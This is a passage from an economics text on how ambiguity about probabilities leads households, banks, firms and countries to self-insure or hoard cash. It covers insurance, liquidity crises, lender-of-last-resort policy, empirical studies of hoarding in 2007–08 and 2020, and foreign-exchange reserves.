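Ambiguity about an index can stop trade because the two sides fear opposite errors. The household in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 and thinks the policy may fail to pay after anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of losses, so the chance of a payout is between 12 and 20 per cent. If both sides average over this range, the insurer breaks even at 0.16 per unit and the household would pay up to 0.27 for the first unit. If both have maxmin preferences, the insurer assumes the policy always pays and needs 0.20, while the household assumes it fails after 40 per cent of losses and would pay no more than 0.20. The whole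 gain from trade disappears, although neither side believes the other is dishonest.

### Turning to self-insurance and savings

People who distrust an insurance policy can instead spend the money on reducing the potential loss, which is called self-insurance. Insurers often require this anyway, for example a firewall in a building or a management plan for a forest. In *The self-insurance clauses puzzle*, Couture, Brunette and colleagues (2016) ask whether clauses requiring self-insurance are needed, using a model in which people choose both insurance and self-insurance.

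If insurance costs π per unit of cover, people should spend on self-insurance until one more unit of spending reduces the loss by only 1/π. At a price of 0.25, a unit of premium buys 4 units of cover, so a firewall is worth extending as long as a unit of spending prevents at least 4 units of damage. This rule does not depend on attitudes to risk. Couture and colleagues show that it also holds under ambiguity if the insurer can observe the self-insurance measures, so people would take these measures without a clause requiring them.

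They also conclude that ambiguity-averse people will self-insure more if the insurer can't observe the measures, but this does not follow from their model. Ambiguity aversion replaces the probability of loss with the same, more pessimistic one in the conditions for both kinds of spending. Combining the two conditions cancels this probability and again leaves 1/π, as long as people buy some insurance.

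The rule changes if the insurer may not pay. A firewall reduces the damage whether or not the claim succeeds, so it becomes worth extending further. Couture and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pannequin and co-authors in which participants bought less insurance and more self-insurance when the price of insurance rose, as the theory predicts. But participants seemed to aim for a fixed total amount of protection, without comparing what an extra unit of spending would achieve in each.

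Savings are a more general alternative to insurance because they are available after any loss. In the next table, a household with logarithmic utility has 100 today and 100 tomorrow, with a known 20 per cent chance of losing 50 tomorrow. It can save at zero interest or pay 0.20 today for each unit of cover.

| Failure rate the household plans for | Cover bought | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | −5.0 |
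| 10% | 35.8 | −1.2 |
| 20% | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 37% or more | 0 | 7.9 |

A household that fully trusts the insurer to pay insures the whole loss and borrows 5 to spread the premium over the two periods. If the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, a household that averages over the possible rates acts on the second row of the table, while a maxmin household, which plans for the worst rate, acts on the third. Once the failure rate reaches about 37 per cent, the household relies on savings alone.

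These savings are a poor replacement for a policy that pays. The household gives up 50 units of cover but saves only 12.9 more, because it does not need the extra savings if the loss never happens.

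## Why banks and traders hoard liquidity in a crisis

Banks and traders insure one another against sudden needs for cash. A bank that loses deposits borrows from one that has not, and a trading desk with losses draws on capital that the firm's other desks do not need. Together they need less cash than if each held enough to survive alone, but a trader who needs cash late in a crisis may find that others have already used it. Traders who begin to fear this keep their cash for themselves, much as households do when they distrust their insurer.

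Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, argue that this hoarding is wasteful because each trader prepares for a misfortune that could happen to any one of them but not to all of them.

### Two waves of need

Their model begins at the start of a crisis, when each of many identical traders holds Z in cash. With probability q₁, a first wave of trouble arrives and a random half of the traders need cash at once. A second wave may follow, in which the other half need it. The probability that both waves arrive is q₂. After the crisis, a unit of leftover cash is worth β to anyone.

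The traders agree in advance to pool their cash, for example by depositing it with a bank. The pool pays c₁ to each trader in the first wave and c₂ to each in the second. When cash is scarce, c₁ + c₂ = 2Z, so a larger payment to early traders leaves less for late ones. If the second wave never comes, each trader who did not need cash keeps 2Z − c₁.

Suppose Z is 100, the utility of cash in the crisis is logarithmic, q₁ is 20 per cent, q₂ is 5 per cent and β is 0.005. Cash is scarce because a trader in need would ideally spend 200, the point at which marginal utility falls to 0.005. If the traders know all the odds, the best plan satisfies

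q₁u′(c₁) = q₂u′(c₂) + (q₁ − q₂)β

The left side is the value of giving early traders one more unit, and the right side is the value of holding that unit back for a late trader or until the crisis ends. The solution is to pay 133.3 to early traders and 66.7 to late ones. Early traders get more because a second wave follows the first only one time in four, so cash held back for it probably won't be needed.

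Now add ambiguity. The traders still know q₁ and q₂, and each knows that its own chance of needing cash at some point is 12.5 per cent. On average, this consists of a 10 per cent chance of being early and a 2.5 per cent chance of being late. But no trader knows whether it is more likely than others to be late. Each thinks that its chance of being late could be higher or lower than average by up to K, with the opposite change in its chance of being early. With maxmin preferences, the traders choose c₁ and c₂ to maximise

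min over x from −K to K of { (q₁/2 − x)u(c₁) + (q₂/2 + x)u(c₂) + ½(q₁ − q₂)β(2Z − c₁) }

As long as late traders receive less than early ones, being late is the worse outcome, so the worst value of x is K. The condition for the best plan becomes

(q₁/2 − K)u′(c₁) = (q₂/2 + K)u′(c₂) + ½(q₁ − q₂)β

A higher K lowers the weight on early needs and raises the weight on late ones, so the traders move cash from the first wave to the second.

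| K, in percentage points | Possible chance of being late | Paid to early traders | Paid to late traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 133.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 1.5% to 3.5% | 114.6 | 85.4 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 4.5% | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, the traders have stopped insuring one another, and each relies on its own 100. This happens when K is 1.875 percentage points. Further ambiguity has no effect because the two payments are now equal, so a trader doesn't mind whether it is early or late, and every prior gives the same expected utility. If late traders received more than early ones, traders would fear being early instead.

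Caballero and Krishnamurthy apply the model to the trading desks of an investment bank in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. A desk in an unrelated market might suddenly fear that other desks would use up the firm's spare capital first, and demand that the firm set aside more for that desk's market. If every desk did the same, the firm would have less capital to send to whichever market needed it first. Liquidity would then fall even in markets unconnected to Russia.

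### A fear that cannot be right for everyone

In the last row of the table, each trader acts as if its chance of being late were 4.375 per cent. Any one trader could be right. But if all of them were, the second wave, which affects half of them, would have a probability of 8.75 per cent, and they all know it is 5 per cent. Caballero and Krishnamurthy call this a collective bias. *Musical chairs* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2008) compares it to a children's game in which only one child will be left without a seat, but each is convinced that they will be the one.

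This bias does the most harm when the crisis ends after one wave, which is the most likely case. The early traders have only 100 each instead of 133.3, while the others hold 100 that they do not need. Before the crisis, moving one unit from the late payment to the early one would add 0.00100 to a trader's expected utility in the first wave, at the average odds. It would subtract only 0.00025 in the second wave and 0.00038 if the second wave never came.

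This waste requires both ambiguity and a shortage of cash. If each trader had 250 instead of 100, it could spend the ideal 200 on its own whether it was early or late, so its doubts about the order would not matter. In an earlier model, *Financial System Risk and Flight to Quality*, Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2005) likewise find that ambiguity-averse traders behave like standard ones when the collateral behind financial promises is plentiful. If cash is scarce but K is zero, even extremely risk-averse traders make the best use of what they have. They would give late traders more than 66.7, but so would a central bank with the same preferences.

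The argument also depends on everyone knowing the odds for the market as a whole. If the true chance of a second wave were 15 per cent, the best plan would be to pay 107.2 to early traders and 92.8 to late ones, so most of the apparent hoarding would be sensible. Caballero and Krishnamurthy suggest that traders learn these odds from the economy's past behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with their view that such crises begin with unprecedented events. In a new kind of crisis, nobody may know the chance of a second wave, and an outsider would find it hard to tell collective error from reasonable caution.

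### Why a lender of last resort can help

A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, promises to supply cash when private sources run out. In this model, it can improve on the traders' plan even if it knows no more than they do. The central bank does not know which traders are likely to be late, but it cares about their average utility. The unknown differences between them cancel out in the average, leaving

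(q₁/2)u(c₁) + (q₂/2)u(c₂) + ½(q₁ − q₂)β(2Z − c₁)

This is the traders' own objective without x. Any ambiguity-averse trader would reach the same answer if asked to plan for the whole market. In an earlier version of the paper, Caballero and Krishnamurthy note that the lender can help even if it knows less than private traders do about their individual shocks.

Suppose the central bank promises 20 to every late trader, and K is 2 percentage points. The traders can hold back less of their own cash for the second wave, so they raise the payment to early traders from 100 to 110. This leaves 90 for each of the others, and the central bank's 20 would bring late traders up to 110. Early traders therefore receive 10 more in every crisis, although the central bank pays only if a second wave arrives.

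A promise of 20 to early traders has the opposite effect on private plans. The traders again want the two payments to be equal, so they cut their own contribution to early traders from 100 to 90 and hold back more for the second wave, which was already getting too much. The next table compares the benefits of the two promises per trader, in units of cash after the crisis.

| Who receives the promised 20 | Expected cost | Benefit if private plans stay the same | Benefit after private plans change |
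|---|---|---|---|
| Late traders | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Early traders | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

If traders did not change their plans, each promise would bring a benefit of about 1.8 per unit of expected cost. Once they respond, the benefit rises to 3.3 for the late promise and falls to 1.6 for the early one, because frequent intervention encourages traders to hoard even more of their own cash for an unlikely second wave. Early support still does some good in the example, but less than the money alone would have done.

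Caballero and Krishnamurthy extend the argument to many waves. When ambiguity is high enough for traders to treat all waves alike, a given pledge has the same total benefit whichever wave it covers, but its expected cost is lower for later waves because they are less likely. The lender should therefore cover the last wave first, and cover the one before it only after fully replacing private provision for the last.

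Traders in this model take fewer precautions against the second wave when they expect a rescue. Such moral hazard is the usual objection to a lender of last resort, but these traders were taking too many precautions to begin with. The lender's promise must be credible, however. Caballero and Krishnamurthy argue that when central banks' first efforts failed to end the turmoil of 2007, market participants began to doubt that central banks had the means to act as lenders of last resort. This new doubt weakened the remedy for the original one. The central bank may also be tempted to break its promise when the second wave arrives if the direct benefit of paying is below the cost, because the promise has already freed the private funds.

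A more basic objection is that the traders' plan is already the best available by their own maxmin criterion, so the central bank can't improve it. The case for intervention depends on judging the plan by what the traders actually consume, on average, rather than by how safe it makes them feel beforehand. Caballero and Krishnamurthy defend this by imagining that the crisis repeats many times, with each trader sometimes more and sometimes less likely than average to be late. The central bank then maximises the average benefit over these crises. This defence is reasonable for traders who face many similar crises, but weaker for those who expect only one.

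### Bank runs without ambiguity

The standard theory explains panics without ambiguity. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, study a bank that lets depositors withdraw at any time but invests in projects that pay well only if held until they mature. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 100 depositors each put in 1. Each unit invested is worth 1 if the bank sells early and 2 if it waits. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 depositors who need money early withdraw early, each of the other 75 receives 1.81 later.

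But if a depositor expects more than 56 of the 100 to withdraw, waiting will pay less than 1.28, so it is better to withdraw too. Once 79 people ask for their money, the bank cannot pay them all. There are therefore two equilibria, one calm and one with a run, and almost anything that changes depositors' expectations could move them from the first to the second.

A depositor who joins a run is right to do so because the others really are withdrawing, whereas the traders who hoard cash cannot all be right about their odds. The remedies also work differently. Deposit insurance stops a run because depositors no longer lose by waiting, so the insurer may never have to pay. Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model has only one equilibrium, so the lender has no bad equilibrium to rule out. Its promise helps by reducing what traders lose if they are hit in the second wave, and it must pay whenever that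 wave arrives.

### Contagion through beliefs

Ambiguity aversion can also spread a run from one bank to another with no financial connection to it. *Uncertainty Aversion and Systemic Risk* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2018) models investors with deposits in two banks, each of which makes a different kind of risky loan. The investors are unsure how likely each kind is to succeed, but they rule out as too implausible the possibility that both are very unlikely to succeed.

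Suppose a deposit of 1 in either of two banks returns 2 if the bank's loans succeed and nothing if they fail, while an early withdrawal returns 1. The chance of success at each bank could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.8, but the product of the two chances is always 0.36, so a low chance at one bank means a high chance at the other. For an investor with a deposit in both banks, the worst prior is 0.6 at each, which gives the two deposits an expected payoff of 2.4. For an investor with a deposit in only one, the worst prior is 0.45, which gives an expected payoff of 0.9. That is less than the 1 from withdrawing early, so this investor would rather hold cash. Each deposit therefore hedges the other, as bets on the two colours do in Ellsberg's unknown urn.

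Bad news about the first bank now reduces what its loans will pay if they succeed. An ambiguity-neutral investor who puts both chances at 0.6 leaves that bank if the payment falls by more than 17 per cent, but stays in the other. The maxmin investor stays in both banks for a fall of up to 31 per cent, because leaving one would lose the hedge. After a larger fall, this investor leaves both, although nothing has happened to the second bank. Ambiguity aversion thus makes runs less frequent but more likely to spread from one bank to another.

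The same reasoning can stop banks from lending at all. If one bank holds only cash, investors will value the other bank's loan at its worst prior, 0.45, and refuse to fund it. Each bank therefore lends only if it expects the other to lend. Giving banks more cash does not end this credit crunch, because a lack of cash did not cause it. Dicks and Fulghieri conclude that after a large shock, a central bank may have to support healthy banks as well as the one in trouble. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Credit Supply* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem, in which ambiguity-averse banks charge more for loans and ration them more tightly when inflation is more uncertain.

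Risk aversion could also spread a run if losses at one bank made investors poorer and therefore less willing to bear risk elsewhere. Dicks and Fulghieri point out that these losses would have to be large relative to investors' total wealth. Their mechanism can work with smaller losses, but their two-bank example may overstate its strength in practice, since each bank holds half of every investor's deposits. In their version with many banks, once the number is large enough, contagion requires more uncertainty about individual banks as more banks are added.

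### Weak balance sheets or unfamiliar assets

Krishnamurthy (2009), in *Amplification Mechanisms in Liquidity Crises*, compares the ambiguity explanation with one that relies on debt and in which everyone knows the odds. Suppose a hedge fund owns one unit of an asset worth 100, owes 85 and must have at least 10 of its own money behind each unit it holds. It has 15, so it meets the rule. If the price drops to 93, its own money falls to 8, and it must sell a fifth of the asset. Such sales push the price down further, which forces this fund and others like it to sell more.

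Krishnamurthy illustrates the ambiguity mechanism with two groups of investors who may each have to sell an asset worth 100. A bank has promised to buy at that price but has only 150, so if both groups sell, each receives 75. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of having to sell. If these chances are independent, both groups sell 1 per cent of the time, and the asset trades at a discount of 0.25. A maxmin investor who does not know how closely the two groups' needs are linked assumes that if one sells, the other will too. The discount is then 2.5, ten times as large, even though each group's chance of having to sell is still 10 per cent.

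Both mechanisms can justify a lender of last resort, but they suggest different precautions. A fund that borrows heavily ignores the harm its forced sales would do to other funds, which is a reason to limit debt in advance. A crisis caused by unfamiliar assets is harder to prepare for, because regulators may understand those assets no better than investors do, and making everyone hold more cash at all times would be expensive. Krishnamurthy tentatively suggests limiting how large a new type of asset can become before a crisis has tested it, perhaps through a tax.

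Krishnamurthy doubts that debt alone explains the crisis that began in 2007, because banks were well capitalised and had plenty of cash at the start of that year. The direct losses on subprime mortgages, at most about 500 billion dollars, were also small relative to the damage that followed. However, debt and ambiguity aversion can reinforce each other, since falling prices weaken balance sheets whatever the cause.

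### Does it take a new kind of shock?

Caballero and Krishnamurthy prefer ambiguity to extreme risk aversion as an explanation mainly because investors seem to panic over new kinds of loss rather than merely large ones. An extremely risk-averse investor would be cautious whenever risk is high, even when the risk is familiar. They support their view by comparing similar events that had different effects.

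In 1970 the Penn Central railroad defaulted on 82 million dollars of commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt, and investors stopped buying such debt from other companies too. When Mercury Finance defaulted on 500 million dollars of commercial paper in 1997, the market barely reacted. The near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 alarmed investors around the world, but large losses at another hedge fund, Amaranth, did not in 2006, when investors understood hedge funds better.

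These comparisons are suggestive, but novelty was not the only difference within each pair. Krishnamurthy notes that companies issuing commercial paper in 1970 lacked the back-up credit lines that later became standard. Cash was therefore scarcer in 1970, and in the model scarcity matters as much as ambiguity. Mercury's problem also soon turned out to be accounting fraud, which implied little about other borrowers. Finally, the researchers chose these cases knowing how they ended, so the cases cannot show how often new shocks pass without a panic.

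A bank run can happen without a new kind of shock. *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024) describes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 as a textbook bank run. The bank had lost money on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, which is one of the oldest risks in banking. A new kind of shock may still be necessary for the type of hoarding that Caballero and Krishnamurthy describe.

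Novelty would also matter to investors who are neutral to ambiguity. When an asset has a short history, one surprising loss can greatly change their estimate of the odds, as in Ma and Zhang's model of learning about recessions. Krishnamurthy replies that such investors would pay less for the asset but stay in the market, whereas many investors withdrew in these crises. Maxmin preferences can explain the withdrawal because they create a range of prices at which investors neither buy nor sell. Trade can also stop if buyers suspect that sellers know which assets are bad. Krishnamurthy considers this a weaker explanation because it applies to old assets as much as new ones, though sellers' information advantage may well be greater when an asset is new.

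Laboratory experiments can rule out some of these alternatives. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Price Formation and Trading Behavior*, Li, Ockenfels and Wilde (2021) found that ambiguity lowered both prices and trading activity in an experimental asset market. This supports the idea that unknown odds can make a market less liquid, but it does not show that they cause hoarding in a real crisis.

Measuring the collective bias would be a more direct test. Regulators could ask each bank what probabilities it uses in its crisis plans for a market-wide shortage and for needing cash after other banks have used up the available supply. If the banks agreed on the probability of a shortage, but their probabilities of needing cash late added up to more than that figure allowed, they would be making the error in the model. Extreme risk aversion would make banks hold more cash without distorting either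 probability. As in a survey of robust consumers, regulators would need to ask for the probabilities behind the plans, not the banks' best guesses.

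## Evidence on cash hoarding by banks and firms

Researchers have measured how much cash banks and firms hoarded in 2007 and 2008. The reason is much harder to establish, because a bank holds more cash both when it doubts its own estimates and when it knows its outflows have become larger or harder to replace.

### UK banks

The clearest measure of banks' demand for cash comes from the United Kingdom, where large banks set their own targets, about once a month, for how much money to keep at the Bank of England. The Bank of England supplied enough money to meet the combined targets and paid its policy rate on each bank's balance as long as the average stayed close to the target. In *Precautionary Hoarding of Liquidity and Inter-Bank Markets*, Acharya and Merrouche (2011) followed the daily balances of ten banks that handle the country's large payments, from January 2007 to June 2008.

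The banks' balances at the Bank of England were about 30 per cent higher after 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from funds that held subprime mortgage securities. The first jump, of 24 per cent, came about a month later because the banks could not change their targets sooner. A second jump, of 15.5 per cent, coincided with the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. By then banks could react at once, because the Bank of England paid interest on balances within 30 per cent of the target, rather than within 1 per cent as before.

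Acharya and Merrouche tested whether the extra reserves were precautionary by comparing busy and quiet payment days. Payments fall by more than half on US holidays, for example, so banks know in advance roughly how much money will move, but not which of them will run short. The traders in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model similarly know the odds for the whole market but not for themselves.

On days when predicted payments were one standard deviation above average, a typical bank's reserves were about 0.14 standard deviations below their usual level before the crisis, but only about 0.04 below during it. The ten banks together therefore still held less than usual on these busy days, though Acharya and Merrouche describe the change as a rise in reserves. The three banks with the most loans relative to retail deposits, which relied heavily on markets for funding, did hold more than usual on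 busy days, by about 0.08 standard deviations.

The banks with the riskiest funding also raised their targets soon after the crisis began, while those with the safest funding waited until 2008 and raised theirs by less. Ordinary precaution explains this well, because the banks most likely to lose funding prepared the most. Ambiguity may have added to their caution, since a weak bank is probably also less sure of its prospects, but it isn't needed to explain the data. Heavy hoarding by banks with little reason to expect trouble would be stronger evidence of a collective bias.

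Hoarding had a small effect on overnight interest rates. Before the crisis, a 30 per cent increase in these banks' reserves was associated with rates about 2.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower, because banks with spare cash lent it. During the crisis, the same increase was associated with rates 0.6 to 0.8 basis points higher. This reversal is consistent with hoarding, but the average gap between the unsecured overnight rate and the policy rate rose by less than one basis point.

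Interest rates are a better test of whether banks hoarded because they feared that borrowers would default. Reserves had much the same effect on the rate for loans secured on UK government bonds, where a default would cost the lender little, as on the rate for unsecured loans. In unsecured loans between banks, a lender whose reserve target was one standard deviation higher charged 1.3 basis points more during the crisis, after allowing for the borrower's own reserves. Fear of default therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and lenders' own need for cash seems to have mattered too.

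### US banks

*Precautionary Reserves and the Interbank Market* (Ashcraft, McAndrews and Skeie, 2009) studies about 700 US banks, using their minute-by-minute balances at the Federal Reserve and overnight loans inferred from payment records. Reserves beyond the legal requirement were $1 billion to $2 billion for most of 2007 but rose to about $9 billion that August. By early October 2008 they exceeded $130 billion, although they still earned no interest.

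Banks' total reserves are a poor measure of hoarding. When one bank lends its reserves, another receives them, so the total depends mainly on how much the Federal Reserve supplies, and its emergency lending was adding to the supply. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that the overnight rate stayed above zero, so banks were giving up interest to hold the extra reserves. The rate also became erratic, and between August and December 2007 it was at times more than 400 basis points below the Federal Reserve's target in the last hour of trading, and at other times more than 100 above it.

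Their model explains hoarding without ambiguity or even risk aversion. A small bank cannot borrow from other banks late in the day. It holds reserves m, and its late payments may then bring in or take out any amount up to z, with all amounts equally likely. Holding a unit of reserves costs the interest R that it could have earned elsewhere. A unit of shortfall costs R_w, which is the central bank's lending rate plus the damage to the bank's reputation from borrowing there. The bank adds reserves until

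R = R_w · (z − m)/(2z)

where the fraction is the chance of a shortfall. Rearranging gives m = z(1 − 2R/R_w). The table shows the result when R is 2 per cent.

| Largest possible outflow, z | Cost of a shortfall, R_w | Reserves held |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 20 |
| 200 | 5% | 40 |
| 100 | 8% | 50 |
| Either 100 or 200, maxmin preferences | 5% | 40 |

A risk-neutral bank doubles its reserves when the possible outflow doubles, because a shortfall carries a penalty that the bank tries to avoid even under ordinary risk. A response proportional to the size of a small uncertainty therefore does not point to ambiguity for banks, although it did for households, because prudence depends on the variance.

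Ambiguity aversion would add to these reserves. A bank that gave the two possible values of z equal weight would hold 26.7, while the maxmin bank would hold 40. But a bank that knew its largest outflow was 200 would also hold 40.

Payments became less predictable when the crisis began. In August 2007 daily payments averaged over 200 billion dollars more than normal calendar patterns would predict. Fear of default seems to have become important later. The share of lenders making no loans to other banks had changed little earlier in the crisis, but it rose from about 22 per cent in March 2008 to 31 per cent that October. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore attribute the early reluctance to lend mainly to volatile payments.

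Berrospide (2013), in *Bank Liquidity Hoarding and the Financial Crisis*, found that US commercial banks also held more liquid assets in anticipation of write-downs on their securities. A bank can prepare for expected losses even if it has no doubt about the probabilities, so this hoarding need not reflect ambiguity aversion. Regulation makes later episodes even harder to interpret. Since 2015, international rules have required large banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of severe outflows, so a bank may keep cash simply to comply.

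### Firms that drew on their credit lines

Firms also rushed to raise cash. In the last quarter of 2008, new loans to large US companies were 47 per cent lower than in the previous quarter. Yet business loans on US banks' books rose by about 100 billion dollars, from about 1.5 trillion, between September and mid-October. Ivashina and Scharfstein (2010), in *Bank lending during the financial crisis of 2008*, trace most of this increase to credit lines, which let a firm borrow up to an agreed limit on terms fixed in advance. They found 34 announcements of firms drawing on these lines between mid-August and December, totalling 26.8 billion dollars, and none in the preceding three months.

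Twenty of these firms said they wanted liquidity or flexibility during the credit crisis. The vehicle-parts maker Dana said it was acting "at a time of ambiguity in the capital markets", though it probably did not mean ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. Others gave ordinary reasons, such as making an acquisition or repaying maturing debt.

Drawing on a credit line as a precaution can be cheap. The electricity company Duke Energy had about 1 billion dollars in cash and drew another billion from its credit line. It had been paying 0.09 per cent a year on the unused line, and now paid 0.40 per cent above Libor, the benchmark rate for loans between banks. If Duke could earn Libor on the money, drawing it cost an extra 3.1 million dollars a year. If losing access to the line would have cost Duke 100 million dollars, a 3.1 per cent annual chance of losing it would have justified the decision, even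 without ambiguity aversion.

Many firms also had reason to worry about their own credit. Twenty of the 30 firms with a credit rating were below investment grade, and 13 of those 20 could borrow more cheaply on their credit lines than in the market at the time. Drawing early let a firm borrow on the old terms before its finances deteriorated further.

Fear of bank failure probably also mattered. Business loans stopped rising soon after 14 October, when the US government bought shares in nine large banks and began to guarantee new bank debt. Ivashina and Scharfstein describe the drawdowns as part of a run on the banks. As in a depositor run, each firm that drew on its credit line made the banks less able to lend to others. Banks that had shared more credit lines with Lehman Brothers, and so could expect larger drawdowns after its failure, cut new lending by more.

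Lei Li, Philip Strahan and Song Zhang found that when firms rushed to borrow in March 2020, business loans at US banks rose by nearly half a trillion dollars in three weeks, about five times the increase after Lehman's failure. The pandemic was an unfamiliar shock, so ambiguity is a plausible cause. However, many firms were also about to lose much of their revenue and could foresee needing cash for wages and rent.

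Banks met this demand but tightened their standards for new loans. According to *What explains the crash of bank stock prices during COVID 19*, bank share prices moved more closely with gross drawdowns than with drawdowns net of firms' deposits. This suggests that banks were short of capital rather than cash, since a bank needs capital to support a drawn loan even if the money comes back as a deposit. Banks with large gross drawdowns made fewer term loans. Precautionary drawdowns by some firms can therefore reduce the credit available to others, even when banks have plenty of cash.

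### Attempts to measure ambiguity

These episodes show how much cash banks and firms wanted, but not how unsure they were of the odds. Other studies try to measure ambiguity separately from risk and relate it to how much cash firms hold.

Neamtiu, Shroff and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity on Managerial Investment and Cash Holdings*, measure ambiguity in the whole economy by the variance premium and by disagreement among professional forecasters about corporate profits. The variance premium is the amount by which the stock-market variance implied by option prices exceeds a statistical forecast of it. When ambiguity is higher by these measures, firms invest less and hold more cash. As in the theory of irreversible investment, ambiguity also lowers the value of investment opportunities, whereas risk raises it.

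The contrast between ambiguity and risk supports their interpretation, but neither measure isolates ambiguity. Option prices can also rise because investors have become more averse to known risk. Forecasters may disagree while each is confident, and a manager may be unsure even when forecasters agree. Both measures also take the same value for every firm at a given date, so anything else that changes in bad times could affect the results. Neamtiu and colleagues report that the results survive controls for risk, investor sentiment and economic conditions, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

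In *Uncertainty of uncertainty and firm cash holdings*, Goodell, Goyal and Urquhart use a related measure, the volatility of a news-based index of economic policy uncertainty, in 22 countries. Firms hold more cash when the index is more volatile. Goodell and colleagues suggest that firms want cash ready in case investment becomes attractive again. Firms could have that motive even if they knew all the odds, so the extra cash may not be a response to ambiguity, although it resembles one.

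Friberg and Seiler (2017), in *Risk and ambiguity in 10-Ks*, measure risk and ambiguity from the wording of US firms' annual reports between 1995 and 2013. Measured ambiguity is high in high-tech industries, for example, and measured risk is high for firms that sell standardised goods. They compare each firm with itself in different years, so permanent differences between industries cannot drive the results. Firms hold more cash when their ambiguity is higher, and are more likely to use derivatives (contracts that pay according to a specified price or event) when their risk is higher.

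This is probably the best evidence that ambiguity leads firms to hold cash, because the two kinds of uncertainty are associated with different precautions. An airline can buy a contract that pays if fuel becomes expensive, but a software company cannot easily buy one against a rival product nobody has yet imagined. Cash is useful to both. However, other factors could affect both the wording of a firm's report and its cash holdings. For example, a firm entering a new market may describe its prospects more vaguely and also save for investments it plans there.

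### When ambiguity aversion means less cash

Breuer, Rieger and Soypak (2017), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Ambiguity Aversion*, find the opposite relationship. They study differences in investors' aversion to ambiguity rather than changes in ambiguity itself. Shareholders value a firm's cash less when investors are more averse to ambiguity, and managers respond by holding less.

The explanation is that planning for the worst makes cash more valuable when a firm keeps it to survive a bad year, but less valuable when the firm keeps it for uncertain investments. Suppose a firm keeps 100 to spend next year on a project like the earlier one, worth either 150 or 70, that it cannot finance in any other way. Shareholders who consider the odds even value the cash at 110, but maxmin shareholders who plan for a 0.3 chance of success value it at 94 and would rather have the 100 now as a dividend.

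Ambiguity-averse managers may also choose to hold less cash, according to a model by Lee and Rivera (2019). In models with risk alone, a more volatile cash flow raises the level of cash at which a firm starts paying dividends. In Lee and Rivera's model, ambiguity aversion lowers that level when the ambiguity is about long-term cash flow. One possible explanation is that a cash reserve protects the firm's future profits, and a manager who plans for poor profits has less to protect. The workers who expected low pay had the same reason to spend less on preventing a career-ending accident.

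Firms can respond to ambiguity without changing their cash holdings. One measure of ambiguity, associated with the economist Yehuda Izhakian, uses share prices recorded every five minutes to estimate the probabilities of different returns each day, then calculates how much those probabilities vary from day to day. A constant 20 per cent chance of a large fall adds nothing to measured ambiguity, but a chance that alternates between 10 and 30 per cent does, even though the average is the same. The measure could therefore count predictable changes in risk as ambiguity.

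Herron and Izhakian find in *Real Investment Under Ambiguity* that firms facing high ambiguity invest less in their own operations but bid more often for other companies. They tend to target firms with low ambiguity, and their own ambiguity falls after the deal. They are also less likely to pay entirely in shares. A firm that is unsure of its prospects may therefore spend cash on a business it understands better instead of keeping the cash in reserve.

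## Foreign-exchange reserves as national self-insurance

Most countries lack the credit lines that firms can draw on when they fear losing access to credit, so their central banks hold foreign-exchange reserves instead. These are liquid assets in foreign currencies, mainly government bonds in dollars and euros. A central bank can sell them to pay for imports, repay foreign debts or support its currency when private lenders will not provide the money.

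### The Asian crisis of 1997–98

A country needs reserves most in a sudden stop, when foreign lenders abruptly refuse to renew their loans. It must then repay old debts without new borrowing, so it has to cut imports and investment. Its currency usually falls too, which makes dollar debts harder to repay for anyone who earns local currency. Firms and banks fail, and output drops.

Capital flows to East Asia reversed after Thailand abandoned its fixed exchange rate in July 1997. Aizenman and Lee (2005), in *International Reserves*, recall that the speed of the reversal surprised most observers. East Asian countries had seemed less vulnerable than Latin American ones because they traded more, grew faster and had sounder public finances. Jeanne (2007), in *International Reserves in Emerging Market Countries*, shows that in the five worst-hit countries (Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines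 and Thailand) the shock to capital flows and the loss of reserves were larger than any in recent decades.

At the end of 1997 Korea's usable reserves were only 3 per cent of GDP, while its short-term foreign debt was 20 per cent. Korea had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which demanded policy changes in return. Afterwards many officials adopted the Greenspan–Guidotti rule, under which reserves should at least equal the foreign debt that falls due within a year.

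### How far reserves have grown

Emerging-market countries soon went well beyond that rule. By 2005, according to Jeanne, their reserves were more than four times as large relative to GDP as in 1990, while those of industrial countries had stayed below 5 per cent of GDP. The emerging-market reserves were about five times short-term foreign debt and could have paid for almost seven months of imports, compared with a traditional target of three. Measured in dollars, more than half of the increase came from Asia after the crisis.

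Growth in the world total has since slowed. The total was 12.94 trillion dollars in the second quarter of 2025, according to Nephew and Gweder's *US Dollar's Share of Foreign Reserves Is Little Changed in Exchange-Rate-Adjusted Terms* (2025). A year later the IMF's figure was 13.22 trillion, as EconoTimes reports in *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Some changes in the total involve no new saving. Nephew and Gweder attribute most of the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to a weaker dollar, which raised the dollar value of reserves in other currencies.

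Official reserves no longer account for most of the growth in governments' foreign wealth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) reports that world reserves have changed little in ten years, while the foreign assets of state banks and public pension funds have grown quickly. China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and Korea's public pension fund holds more foreign assets than the Bank of Korea has in reserves. A pension fund's foreign shares are less useful than reserves in a sudden stop, since their price may have fallen and the money belongs to future pensioners.

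### A formula for the right amount

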